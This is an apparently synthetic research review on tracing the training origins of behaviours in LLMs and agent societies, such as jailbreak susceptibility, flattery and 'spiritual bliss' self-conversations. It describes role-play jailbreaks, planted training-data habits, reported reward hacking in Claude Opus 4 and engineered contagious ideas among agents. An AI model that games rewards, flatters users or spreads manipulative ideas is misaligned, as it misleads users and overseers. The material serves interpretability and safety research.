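Removing source models gave the largest cut, 85%, but probably deletes far more data. If each pair drew its two responses evenly from the 20 models, dropping four models would remove about 37% of the pairs. The comparison includes no run that drops four random models. Each way of ranking the pairs picked a different set of four.

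The researchers tried two other ways of ranking the pairs, a language-model judge that scored toxicity and a method based on training gradients. Both did better than the activation method when only 3,000 pairs were removed, but the activation method did best at 30,000. It also cost only about $30 for the whole dataset, compared with $500 for the judge and $320 for the gradients.

Researchers studying agent culture may not know in advance which behaviour to look for. Xiao and Aranguri also compared random user prompts with random training pairs and grouped those that matched. The groups showed that DPO had taught the model to put headings in bold, give longer answers to greetings and comply with harmful requests. They present the formatting jailbreak as a discovery of this method, but in the web version, Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, they write that they first noticed it in logs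 of real users' prompts, and they don't claim that the grouping alone would have found it.

### Predicting what preference data will teach

In *Predictive Data Debugging*, Goodfire later tried to predict what a model would learn from preference data before any training. The team passed the data through a model and recorded which concepts it computed for the preferred and the rejected responses. The predictions explained about 90% of the variation in what DPO then changed. Sun and colleagues used a similar approach to predict changes in Olmo 3's values.

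The team trained Llama models of 8 to 70 billion weights. It mostly used Dolci, the set of about 260,000 pairs used in Olmo 3's preference tuning, but trained the largest model on Tülu 3's preference data. DPO improved the models' general performance but made them more likely to answer harmful requests, often ones framed as fiction. One prompt cast the model as "Data", a rogue AI in a world without ethics, and the preferred response took on the role. After the researchers adjusted the data or the training, the models kept most of the gain in performance without the loss of safety.

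Two of the other findings bear on agent societies. The model learned to write vivid scenes for a genre of fan fiction in which characters break wind in a pond and kill the fish. It also learned to praise users who asked pseudo-profound or nonsensical questions about physics, which the earlier checkpoint had answered neutrally. An agent with that habit might praise another agent's vague remark about quantum minds instead of questioning it, which would make the remark more likely to spread. Goodfire's adjustments reduced this flattery but could not remove it.

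To check the method against a known cause, the team added mentions of goblins to some training responses. The resulting model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to unrelated prompts. The method found the planted data, and adjusting for it suppressed the mentions. The method therefore works on a conspicuous trait from a known source, but a diffuse trait, such as a slightly solemn tone, would be harder to find.

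In September, Ai2 (2026) published its own account of this work, crediting the result to the release of the individual preferred and rejected responses, the intermediate checkpoints, the training recipes and a standard set of tests. Leon Bergen of Goodfire told Ai2 that the team could change one component at a time and compare the outcome with the official Olmo checkpoints, which removed the guesswork about causes. Ai2's claim is sound, although it has an interest in promoting its releases, because removing a pair and retraining is impossible without them. Ai2 also reports that the researchers traced only part of the safety loss to examples with the wrong preference.

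### Habits from supervised fine-tuning

In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) did similar work on the roughly 940,000 prompts in Tülu 3's SFT data. Developers assemble such data in chunks, each meant to teach one thing, and Murray and colleagues argue that models also learn the accidental features of each chunk.

Their tracing tool starts from an odd response. A language model describes the response, and the tool finds the 1,000 training responses with the most similar descriptions and counts which features their prompts share. Tülu 3, for example, sometimes writes code when a question merely uses formal language. When the tool traced this habit, 831 of the 1,000 matches had prompts with elaborate formal vocabulary. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of those uses come from a single coding dataset.

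Shared features show only a correlation, so Murray and colleagues also retrained on altered data. Tülu 3 tends to deny true statements about inventors. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it answers that he didn't. About 250 training examples correctly reject false premises in questions of the same form, such as one about James Watt inventing the aeroplane. Removing these examples, or adding ones that accept true premises, made the false denials rarer. Removing the whole dataset that contained the 250 examples, about 11,000 prompts designed to make the model push back, had the same effect, so chunks of training data can reinforce one another.

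Another test used the phrase "I hope it is correct", which ends 93% of the answers to a certain kind of two-part mathematics problem. A model trained without the phrase never used it, so the phrase didn't come from pretraining. Models trained on a mixture used it more often when a larger share of the examples contained it.

One of the habits traced to training data resembles the storytelling seen in agent societies. Some SFT examples answer an ordinary question with fiction, as when a parent who asks how to interest a child in reading gets a story called "Alex's Literary Adventure". Tülu 3 learned to do the same in about 8% of its answers to the kind of simple questions tested. If that rate carried over to a society with no task, each agent would tell an unrequested story about once every twelve messages, and a researcher who saw only the finished model might think the stories arose spontaneously.

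Murray and colleagues also followed three habits of the 8B model through DPO and RL: short answers in Malay and Indonesian, Python code with no introduction, and a particular style of solution for problems with long backstories. Some habits grew stronger and others weaker, in no pattern the researchers could predict, but they generally didn't disappear. Tülu 3 even kept inventing the output of a mathematics program it had no access to, although its RL rewarded correct mathematical answers and the invented output was often wrong.

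These results may not carry over to long interactions, because the study covered only single replies. In one test, putting any earlier exchange before the question made the false denials rarer, even when the earlier exchanges were correct rejections of false premises, like the training examples that produced the habit. An agent in a society reads pages of other agents' text before it writes, so the habit might be weaker there than in a single reply. Testing the retrained models in groups would show whether it is.

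### The same opinions through five training paths

The order of training also affects what a model retains from its data. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) controlled both the order and the data. They chose survey questions on which the majorities of two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different answers. They also paired groups by education and religion. For each pair, they built 11 training sets in which the share of answers from the first group ran from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points.

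They trained three base models, from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families, along five paths:

- SFT only
- SFT, then DPO
- SFT, then RL
- SFT, then DPO, then RL
- SFT, then RL, then DPO

Their measure of a model's preference is

$$\text{Agr} = \frac{n_1}{n_1 + n_2}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ count the questions on which the model gives the first and the second group's majority answer. A score of 0.5 means that it favours neither. If 70% of the training answers are Democratic and the model scores 0.85, it has amplified the imbalance by 15 points.

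All five paths amplified the imbalance on questions that the training data covered. On other questions, the models leaned the same way but less strongly. Paths that ended in RL amplified the imbalance least, and changing the order of the stages changed the results. Liu, Xu and colleagues suggest that RL gives a model little to learn from once most of its sampled answers agree, because those answers then earn the same reward. Letting the model reason before it answered largely removed the amplification, though the model still followed the majority in its data.

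They then tried to undo an existing preference in Llama 3.1 8B. Another round of SFT on roughly balanced data returned the model to neutral, whatever its initial preference. DPO on balanced data left it close to that preference, and a strongly partisan model needed a clear majority of opposing examples. Some models that went through both DPO and RL never returned to neutral, whatever the data mixture in the final stage.

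The most useful result for agent societies is that models with similar final scores but different training histories differed in how easily their answers could be changed. The researchers tried to change the answers in several ways, including an "override" applied while the model is running. Among the models with two training stages, those that leaned Republican after both stages changed 2% of their answers under the override. Those that were neutral after SFT and leaned Republican only after the final stage changed 10%, and those that were neutral throughout changed 58%. If other agents' messages act in a similar way, they would have more difficulty talking an agent out of a theme that SFT established and DPO preserved than one that first appeared at DPO.

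Smaller models also picked up the preferences when trained on the partisan models' answers to ordinary tasks, although the training data contained no explicit opinion questions. Much of Olmo 3's post-training data consists of other models' answers, so removing every example about a subject might still leave a leaning that those models passed on through examples about something else.

### Changing what a model reads in pretraining

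Changing a trait that is already in the base model calls for changing the pretraining data, which is much more expensive. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes doing this for models of up to 3 billion weights, trained on 500 billion tokens. The researchers wrote a constitution, a list of values for the assistant, and added reflections to documents in the pretraining data, written in the first person by a character with those values. Post-training on dialogues then linked that character to the assistant.

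The resulting models followed the constitution and resisted jailbreaks better, and made fewer misaligned choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas, without losing general ability. When the researchers added the reflections only near the end of pretraining, the models followed the constitution less well and did not change their priorities among values. The benefit of starting early grew with the length of pretraining.

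This experiment adds a character, whereas a study of cultural origins would usually remove one, and its models are far smaller than Olmo 3 32B, but it suggests that timing matters. If a researcher removes stories about conscious machines from midtraining alone and agents still tell them, the stories may still come from the earlier and much larger pretraining corpus.

Influence functions estimate how much a single training document affected a given answer, so they could show which documents to remove. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes how Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty used them to trace the origins of Olmo's social reasoning. Only retraining without the documents can confirm the estimates.

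### Training on text written by agents

An agent society's culture may become training data, since agents now post on public websites. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) collects 232,000 posts and 2.2 million comments from Moltbook's first 12 days, beginning on 27 January 2026. Their topics include consciousness and quasi-religious talk of churches and covenants. Olmo 3 came out in 2025, so it can't have learned its stories from Moltbook, but later models might.

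Brach and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the posts at three strengths. As a control, they trained the same model the same way on an equal number of Reddit posts. They tested truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong, and used another model to score the alignment of open-ended answers.

| Training text | Truthfulness, light / medium / strong training | Alignment, light / medium / strong training |
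|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 36.6 | 93.1 |
| Moltbook posts | 23.1 / 21.2 / 18.7 | 90.6 / 80.0 / 92.5 |
| Reddit posts | 20.9 / 21.3 / 21.4 | 92.5 / 75.0 / 86.9 |

Training on Reddit posts, the control, lowered truthfulness by about 15 points at every strength, so most of the drop from 36.6 to 18.7 was not specific to agent-written text. The Moltbook models scored higher than the Reddit models after light training and lower after strong training, by two to three points in each case. The dip in alignment appeared with both kinds of text at medium strength, with wide uncertainty, and was gone for Moltbook after strong training.

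These tests don't show whether training on Moltbook passes on its culture. To find out, a researcher could run societies on the Moltbook and Reddit versions and count how often each develops churches and covenants. Reddit would not be a sufficient control, because an excess of religious themes might come from the subjects of the Moltbook posts rather than their authors. Human writing on religion and machine minds, matched for length and amount, would be a fairer comparison.

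### Removing AI consciousness and spirituality from one stage

No published study seems to have retrained a model to find the source of a theme that a group shares, but the methods above suggest how to do it. Suppose that a three-agent society on Olmo 3 7B Instruct sustains a theme about AI consciousness or spirituality for at least thirty cycles in 20% of runs after SFT and in 50% after DPO. These rates are invented, but DPO is a sensible place to start because copies of Instruct first built a story together at that stage in the MATS conversations.

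The experiment would go as follows:

1. Before retraining, write down what counts as the theme, and have people or a language model mark the transcripts without knowing which checkpoint produced them.
2. Search the preference data for machine feelings, souls, worship, ritual and enlightenment. Word searches would miss pairs that differ only in solemnity, so the search should also rank pairs by activations, as Xiao and Aranguri did. It would make sense to check the 5,000 multi-turn prompts that Ettinger and colleagues call "Self-Talk" with particular care, because they come closest to a model talking with itself.
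3. Sort the pairs by what they reward. Some will prefer the response with the theme, some will prefer the response without it, and in others both responses will contain it.
4. Run DPO from the published SFT checkpoint on four versions of the data: the original; the data without the flagged pairs; the data without an equal number of pairs on other subjects, matched for source, length and kind of prompt; and the data with extra pairs that prefer the theme.
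5. Run the society on all four models, along with isolated copies of each, for the same number of runs.

The sorting in the third step matters because an assistant's training data probably includes preferred responses that deny having feelings. Deleting every mention could therefore backfire, because it would remove examples that discourage spiritual talk along with those that encourage it.

The version with extra pairs checks whether the experiment can detect a theme taught at this stage. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) is a precedent. It planted habits in OLMo 2 1B by changing between 1.2% and 2.4% of the preference data and running DPO from the SFT checkpoint. To teach false facts about baking cakes, it used pairs that differed only in the fact. For Dolci, 1.2% would be about 3,100 pairs. In one pair, the preferred response might describe a shared ritual and the rejected one a shared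 timetable, with the rest of the text identical.

Each version needs at least two random seeds because identically trained models can differ so much, which brings the total to eight training runs. At the price quoted earlier for the 32B model, the eight runs would cost about $18,000. The same runs with the 7B model should cost much less.

| Result, with the original data giving 50% | What it would show |
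|---|---|
| Falls to about 20% without the flagged pairs; stays near 50% without the matched pairs | The flagged pairs caused most of the rise at DPO |
| Falls about equally in both | The kind of prompt matters, for example creative writing in general, and not the theme |
| Stays near 50% in both; rises with the extra pairs | The experiment can detect a taught theme, but the explicit mentions did not cause this one |
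| Stays near 50% in all three | The test is uninformative, because even deliberate teaching had no effect on the group |
| Rises without the flagged pairs | The removed pairs mainly discouraged the theme |
| Falls in isolated copies but not in groups | The pairs made single agents likelier to raise the theme, but groups sustain it without them |

The outcome in the third row would be the hardest to interpret. The theme could come from pretraining and become visible only because DPO made agents refuse less often or write longer messages. Other models' tendencies could also have entered through pairs on unrelated subjects, as in the distillation experiment, or the filter might have missed some relevant pairs. Retraining on a different subset of the data, such as only the mathematics and coding pairs, would help distinguish these explanations. If the theme still appeared, it probably would not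 come from the conversational content of the preference data.

A partial fall is also likely, since removing Xiao and Aranguri's top pairs still left more than a third of the behaviour. Measuring a partial fall would take many more runs. By the formula given earlier, detecting a drop from 50% to 35% takes about 167 runs per model, compared with 36 for a drop to 20%.

If removing the pairs works, the researchers should put all four models through the remaining RL stage with the same prompts and judge, then run the societies again. Murray and colleagues found that later stages can strengthen or weaken a habit. The theme might return because the judge, Qwen 3 32B, also wrote many of the preferred responses and may reward the same style. In that case, the next experiment would also have to change the judge.

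## What open checkpoints cannot show about closed frontier models

The best-known case of quasi-religious talk between agents is Claude's conversations with copies of itself. Outsiders cannot run retraining experiments on Claude because they have neither the checkpoints nor the data.

### Claude in conversation with itself

Anthropic described the case in May 2025, in the system card (a developer's report on a model's tests and risks) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. In 200 conversations, two copies of Opus 4 talked for 30 turns with no set task. They tended to turn to consciousness, existential questions and mystical themes. In one example, they began by asking what being an AI is like and ended with single words such as "Perfect" and "Eternal" among rows of spirals. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and reported that other Claude models reach it too.

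The emoji counts in the card give a rough measure of how common the style was. The om sign, a sacred symbol in Hinduism and Buddhism, appeared in 32% of the conversations. The spiral appeared in 16.5% and averaged 15 uses per conversation, but one conversation contained 2,725 of the roughly 3,000 spirals in the whole set. Because one conversation can inflate an average this much, the share of conversations that contain a theme is a safer measure.

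Having a task did not always prevent the drift. In automated safety tests that gave the model a task or role, sometimes a harmful one, about 13% of interactions reached the state within 50 turns. In one interaction, Claude began by planning a criminal network with hidden servers and dead drops and ended with Zen phrases about a gateless gate. But when Anthropic let Claude end conversations, it ended conversations with itself at turn 7 on average, so the long exchanges depended partly on a harness that kept them going.

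According to Anthropic, the bliss state emerged "without intentional training for such behaviors". This describes only the developers' intent, so something in the training data may still have caused the behaviour. Anthropic's account of the state gives no figures for earlier snapshots of the model, which could have shown when it began. The company evidently had such snapshots, since it screened 250,000 conversations between real users and an intermediate version of Opus 4 for signs of distress or joy, and tested for reward hacking (gaming a task's scoring) throughout training.

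### Spiritual endings in other models

The bliss state also occurs in models other than Claude. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) reports similar conversations with seven models. Two copies of each model exchanged 60 messages, starting from "Hello!", under a prompt that gave them complete freedom to explore. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then classified each stretch of conversation into one of six phases, the last two being spiritual convergence and a reduction to symbols.

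| Model | Weights | Where its conversations settled |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | Spiritual or symbolic phases |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Closed | Spiritual or symbolic phases |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Open | Spiritual or symbolic phases |
| Qwen3 235B | Open | Spiritual or symbolic phases |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Closed | Mostly earlier phases |
| GPT-4.1 nano | Closed | Mostly earlier phases |
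| Grok 4.3 | Closed | Mostly earlier phases |

The four models at the top reached the state within the first half of the conversation and stayed in it. Both open-weight models are among them, but a random pick of four of the seven models would include both 29% of the time. The sample therefore gives no reason to think that closed models are more or less prone to the state than open ones.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest that the attractor reflects the dynamics of dialogue itself, not a particular model or prompt. Their results support this only in part. Three models mostly stayed out of the state under the same kind of prompt, and two models from one developer, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, behaved differently. Nearly all the conversations began with the same invitation to explore freely, so the prompt may explain some of the similarity. In support of the suggestion, 21 of the 30 conversations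 in the main comparison reached the state, and the four susceptible models can account for at most 20 of them. At least one conversation between copies of GPT-4.1 nano or Grok 4.3 must therefore have reached it.

The same study compared the base and finished versions of Llama 3.1 70B, but only on a questionnaire about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive (animate and full of intention). The base model answered within the human range on three of the four scales, and the finished model scored lower on good, safe and alive. The format of the questions may explain part of the gap, because the base model received them as a plain transcript and the finished model presumably received them in its chat format.

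Conversation had the opposite effect on the scores. After talking to copies of themselves, the six models that took the questionnaire rated the world as more alive and endorsed mechanistic explanations less. Post-training may therefore make a model on its own less inclined to see the world as alive, and a long conversation may restore some of that inclination. These results come from different models, however, because Lopez-Sola and colleagues did not run conversations with either version of Llama. They note that a single pair of checkpoints is not enough to identify which part of post-training is responsible, and they call for survey tests on open models after every stage.

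### Moltbook and its churches

Moltbook opened to AI agents in late January 2026. Most of its agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source harness that wakes an agent every few hours to read the site and perhaps post. Within days, some of them were writing about Crustafarianism, a religion based on lobsters and the shedding of shells.

In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) analysed nine days of activity, covering 27,269 agents and 137,485 posts, and concluded that agents had spontaneously developed governance, economies and organised religion. The religion, Crustafarianism, had five tenets, a lobster god called Lorb, and a doctrine that treated consciousness as moulting and backed-up memory files as a form of survival. The paper counted 153 posts and 51 subscribers for Crustafarianism, or about one post in 900 and one agent in 500.

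Their other findings weaken the case for a shared culture. Only 4.1% of the pairs of agents that interacted did so in both directions, and 88.8% of comments replied to a post rather than to another comment. Activity rose and fell with North American and European business hours, which suggests that people were running many of the agents interactively. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the agents were coordinating around beliefs or reproducing patterns from their training data.

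*Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) mapped the network over twelve days but made no claims about who wrote what, because public traces alone cannot separate human prompting from the agents' own activity. The median account was visibly active for 2.48 minutes, which is hardly enough time to learn a tradition and pass it on.

### How much of Moltbook was human?

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to make that separation by looking at timing. An agent that wakes on a fixed schedule should post at regular intervals, whereas an agent whose owner keeps stepping in should post irregularly. For each account with at least five posts, Li computed the coefficient of variation

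$$\text{CoV} = \frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

where $\mu$ is the average gap between posts and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the gaps. He classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of 9,838 accounts, 15.3% fell in the first group, 54.8% in the second and the rest in between. The other 82% of authors had posted too seldom to classify.

Li then looked for the first post on each of six viral themes and compared how common each theme was before and after a security breach took the site offline.

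| Theme | Timing of the first poster | Share of posts before the outage | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 10.2% | 4.0% |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 0.51% | 0.18% |
| Hostility to humans | Mixed | 0.43% | 0.06% |
| Secret languages | Not classified | 0.75% | 0.48% |
| Phrases such as "my human" | Not classified | 17.2% | 4.4% |

The sixth theme, cryptocurrency, also began with an irregular account and fell by more than half. None of the six began with a clearly autonomous account. The founding post of the "Church of Molt" announced that 63 seats for prophets remained, which Li interprets as human humour. He concludes that people drove most of the behaviour the press reported as emergent.

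The timing measure is less reliable than this suggests. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability $p$ each time, with no human involved. The gaps between its posts have a coefficient of variation of $\sqrt{1-p}$, which is below 0.5 only if the agent posts on more than three quarters of its wake-ups. An agent that posts on one wake-up in five scores 0.89 and falls in the ambiguous middle group. The outage could also have put agents that post regularly over the upper threshold. Ten gaps of 4 hours and one of 44 hours give a value of about 1.5. Unless Li left out the outage, an agent that posted every four hours before and after it would therefore count as human-influenced.

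An account with a low value is not necessarily an independent agent either. The accounts that Li classed as autonomous posted a median of 11.3 times a day, although a four-hour cycle allows only six wake-ups a day. Some may have been simple scripts on a faster timer.

Li relies on the outage to validate the method, but he describes it inconsistently. He says in one place that irregular accounts returned first and made up 87.7% of those posting in the first six hours, and in another that the regular agents resumed before their owners re-engaged. He puts the outage at 44 hours, yet the start and end times he gives are about 68 hours apart, and his data include comments from a day in between. The drop in each theme's share also has several possible explanations. Li attributes the drop in "my human" to disruption of the platform's own posting suggestions and the drop in the religion to the absence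 of human effort, though the evidence is of the same kind in both cases.

He has a good case that Moltbook is poor evidence of spontaneous religion, since any operator could post through an agent and a security flaw let people post as agents they did not own. It is unknown how much of the content people wrote. Finding the first poster also answers only part of the question about culture, because even if a person founded a church as a joke, agents can still take it up, teach it to others and change its doctrine, which would make it cultural content in the sense used here.

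*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) bears on this second step. It studied ideas that spread because each agent that adopts one tries to pass it on. The researchers used a language model to rewrite candidate messages and kept the most contagious. This produced ideas that travelled down chains of ten agents, each of which kept its files but lost its memory between meetings. The same procedure failed on a local copy of Moltbook, where agents trusted posts less than direct messages and unrelated posts diluted the idea. On the real site, the researchers found several attempts to spread ideas in this way but no evidence that any had been very successful.

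The researchers do not conclude that people wrote Moltbook's content, but their results make contagion between agents a less likely explanation for its themes and suggest another source besides human operators. When they asked Kimi K2.5 to write ideas that would spread, 96% of its attempts dealt with consciousness, persistence or the model as a carrier of memory. After they removed wording that might have prompted this, 53% still did. Most other models they tried tended towards similar themes, with Llama 3.3 the main exception. Thousands of agents could therefore write similar scripture without reading each other's.

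### Why open checkpoints cannot replay Moltbook

Rerunning a society on successive checkpoints requires a record of what its agents were given, and Moltbook left none. Price and colleagues could collect text, author names, times and vote counts, but these do not identify the model behind an account. Owners wrote their agents' personalities in files called SOUL.md, and nobody has a complete set. According to the security company Wiz, whose findings Li cites, about 17,000 human accounts controlled the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, and nobody logged which posts those people had asked for.

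The platform's own instruction file suggested starting a discussion about AI and agent life, so an agent that followed it would write about itself even if neither its owner nor its training had prompted it to. The site's history also cannot be repeated. News stories drew in new owners, who had read about the lobster religion before their agents posted anything.

Researchers could still put Olmo agents into a copy of Moltbook loaded with its first two days of posts, give each checkpoint the same personality files, and count how many agents adopt the religion or add to it. The earliest checkpoints would need a simpler harness, because OpenClaw expects agents to use tools. This experiment would show at which stage of training Olmo becomes receptive to a religion it reads about, but not how the religion on Moltbook began.

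### The inferences that fail

Claude's self-conversations have a much simpler set-up than Moltbook, so anyone can repeat them with Olmo. But an explanation that holds for Olmo may not hold for Claude. Each thing that outsiders lack prevents them from making a particular inference from Olmo to Claude.

| What outsiders lack | An inference that fails |
|---|---|
| The training data | A theme in Olmo came from one kind of text, so the same kind of text produced it in Claude |
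| The order and content of the stages | The theme starts at DPO in Olmo, so it started at preference tuning in Claude |
| Details of any training for personality | No stage gives Olmo blissful conversations, so Claude's must come from interaction alone |
| Checkpoints from before and after RL on long agent tasks | RL hardly changes Olmo's groups, so it hardly changes commercial agents |
| Staged checkpoints at frontier scale | Groups of 32B models never invent a rite, so larger models won't either |
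| Prompts and filters that others add | The agent raised the subject without being prompted |

Anthropic's system card describes the training data as "a proprietary mix" of sources that includes public web text up to March 2025. Simon Willison's blog post *System Card* (2025) called this description vague, as he had expected. The card also cites posts on X about earlier Claude models in the bliss state, so later models may have been trained on descriptions of it. Unlike with Olmo, nobody outside Anthropic can check whether they were.

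Developers of closed models may run the training stages in a different order, repeat them or merge them. Liu, Xu and colleagues found that stage order affected how strongly a model held an opinion, even with the same data. A result that depends on DPO following SFT is therefore weak evidence about a model that alternated between the two.

**Personality.** A developer might train a model to be curious, warm and open about its own nature. Two copies with these traits could then reach a blissful state by talking to each other, and it would still be true that the state emerged without intentional training. Olmo's post-training mostly targets skills, safety and general chat, so its checkpoints don't test this possibility. Safety training could have the opposite effect. Kim and colleagues, cited by Lopez-Sola and colleagues, found that it made three open models less likely to attribute consciousness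 to themselves. How personality and safety training combine in Claude is unknown.

Most of Olmo's RL scores a single response to a prompt, while commercial models also train on long tasks where they act step by step. The environments for these tasks can reward odd behaviour. Anthropic found that Opus 4 gamed the task in 15% of cases in one of its training environments and 2% in another, compared with 54% and 4% for Claude Sonnet 3.7. A model with long practice at keeping notes and resuming its own work may well treat a shared text store differently from Olmo, and this could affect an agent society's culture more than any taste in stories. No public pair of checkpoints isolates this kind of training.

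Olmo 3 stops at 32B parameters, and the 405B version of Tülu 3 lacks public pretraining data. Testing open models of several sizes would show a trend, but extrapolating it to frontier models would be risky because behaviour in groups doesn't closely track ability. In tests by Papadopoulos and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread an idea even when the instruction was in its own SOUL.md file. GPT-5.4, also a strong model, was about as susceptible as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave their questionnaires to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, the strongest models they tested, but ran no self-conversations with them, so their study does not show whether these models reach the bliss state.

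In the same study, a 171-word prompt about mindfulness and boundless care changed more than half of the 119 positions on the longer questionnaire. An owner's personality file could easily contain that much instruction. Providers also add controls that researchers can't switch off. The platform blocked some replies in the study's safety tests, and neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Opus 5 lets users set the sampling temperature. Experimenters can therefore rule out a temperature effect on looping in Olmo but not in those two models.

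Experiments on a closed model also become impossible to repeat once its owner retires it. Open weights avoid this problem only if someone keeps running them. Lopez-Sola's team lost hosted access to Qwen3 235B before finishing its tests, but anyone with enough hardware can still run the published weights.

### What carries over

A claim about all language models has to hold for Olmo. If someone argues that any two assistants left alone together will end up in spiritual bliss, a finished Olmo model with no single attractor is a counterexample. Grok 4.3 is also one if its conversations stay out of that state, but researchers can investigate which training stage made the difference only with Olmo. Similarly, if groups of agents running on an SFT checkpoint developed myths in one well-run experiment, that would refute the claim that agents need RL to do so. A counterexample has to meet the terms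 of the claim, so thirty turns without bliss would not refute a prediction about five hundred.

Open models can also prove that a mechanism is possible. Xiao and Aranguri traced a jailbreak in OLMo 2 largely to preference pairs about crude comedy, although nobody had written those pairs to teach it. A training stage can therefore produce behaviour that its developers never intended, so Anthropic's remark about intentional training doesn't rule out a cause in the data. We can't estimate how likely that cause is from this result, because one case in a 7B model is little evidence of how often the mechanism operates elsewhere.

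Methods carry over best from open checkpoints to closed models. A closed-model developer could rank its own preference data and retrain, as outsiders did with OLMo 2. The methods may be less accurate on a different model, so it would help to test them first on a deliberately planted habit, as Goodfire did with goblins.

### Shared recipes or separate lineages

Some evidence suggests that open models can reasonably represent closed ones. Lopez-Sola and colleagues point out that the models in their study share web text, training recipes and ancestry through distillation, in which one model learns from another's output. The eight models, from six developers, agreed completely on 53 of the 119 positions. That figure somewhat overstates their agreement because it includes positions that every model rejected.

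Measurements inside models suggest the same. Papadopoulos and colleagues extracted the direction that corresponds to the language of the spreading ideas they studied from Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 32B, which come from different companies. In both models it lay close to the directions for an oracle, an echo and an eldritch being, and far from the one for a student. A mystical voice seems to lie close to much the same directions in unrelated model lineages.

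The opposing view rests on how often lineages differ. In the cooperation games, later training moved some lineages in opposite directions. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 share a developer and presumably much of their training, yet only one settled into the bliss state. If two Claude models can differ this much, results from Olmo may not hold for either.

Distillation makes open checkpoints a poor guide to when a behaviour began in a closed model. If a closed model acquires a solemn style during RL and an open developer uses its answers as SFT examples, the open model will learn the style at SFT. The two finished models will sound the same, and a stage-by-stage comparison of the open one will correctly find a jump at SFT, but the style began during RL in the closed model. Olmo's remarks about being tested may be a real example, since DeepSeek R1, the likely source, may have picked up the habit in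 some other way.

Shared training recipes are a reasonable starting point for predicting what a finished closed model will do, especially when several open lineages agree. But differences between lineages seem to matter more than shared recipes when trying to identify which training stage produced the behaviour.

### What developers could release

Closed developers could answer many of these questions without publishing any weights. The easiest step would be to run a fixed set of self-conversations on saved snapshots from each stage and publish the rates. Anthropic already did this kind of repeated testing for reward hacking. If it ran 200 conversations per snapshot, as many as in its original set, it could reliably detect a rise from 13% to 25% between two stages, which requires 164 per snapshot by the formula used earlier.

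The results would be interpretable if the developer published a short description of its training stages, giving their order, the kinds of data in each, whether the model was trained for personality, and how many training documents describe AI systems in spiritual states. The developer could count these documents without releasing them.

Outside evaluators could go further if developers let them query the snapshots on the company's own computers. They would need:

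- the same harness for every snapshot, with control of the system prompt and the temperature
- a plain-text mode for the base model
- permission to run groups, since most access programmes are built around one user and one model
- assurance that the snapshots stay available until others have repeated the work

Early snapshots may answer harmful requests that the finished model refuses. This is a good reason not to publish their weights, but a weak reason to refuse supervised access to them.

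A developer would still have to retrain without the suspected data to find the cause within a training stage. Lopez-Sola and colleagues propose a version of this for open models, dividing the preference data into examples that teach helpfulness and examples that teach harmlessness. Retraining a frontier model would be expensive, but a company could first try this on a smaller model from the same recipe and let outsiders run the comparison.

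Platforms for agents could help more simply by recording which model wrote each post and whether a person had triggered it, so that researchers would not have to guess from the timing. Li had no posts of known authorship to check his method against. Honest logs from the owners of even a few hundred agents would have shown how often it was wrong.
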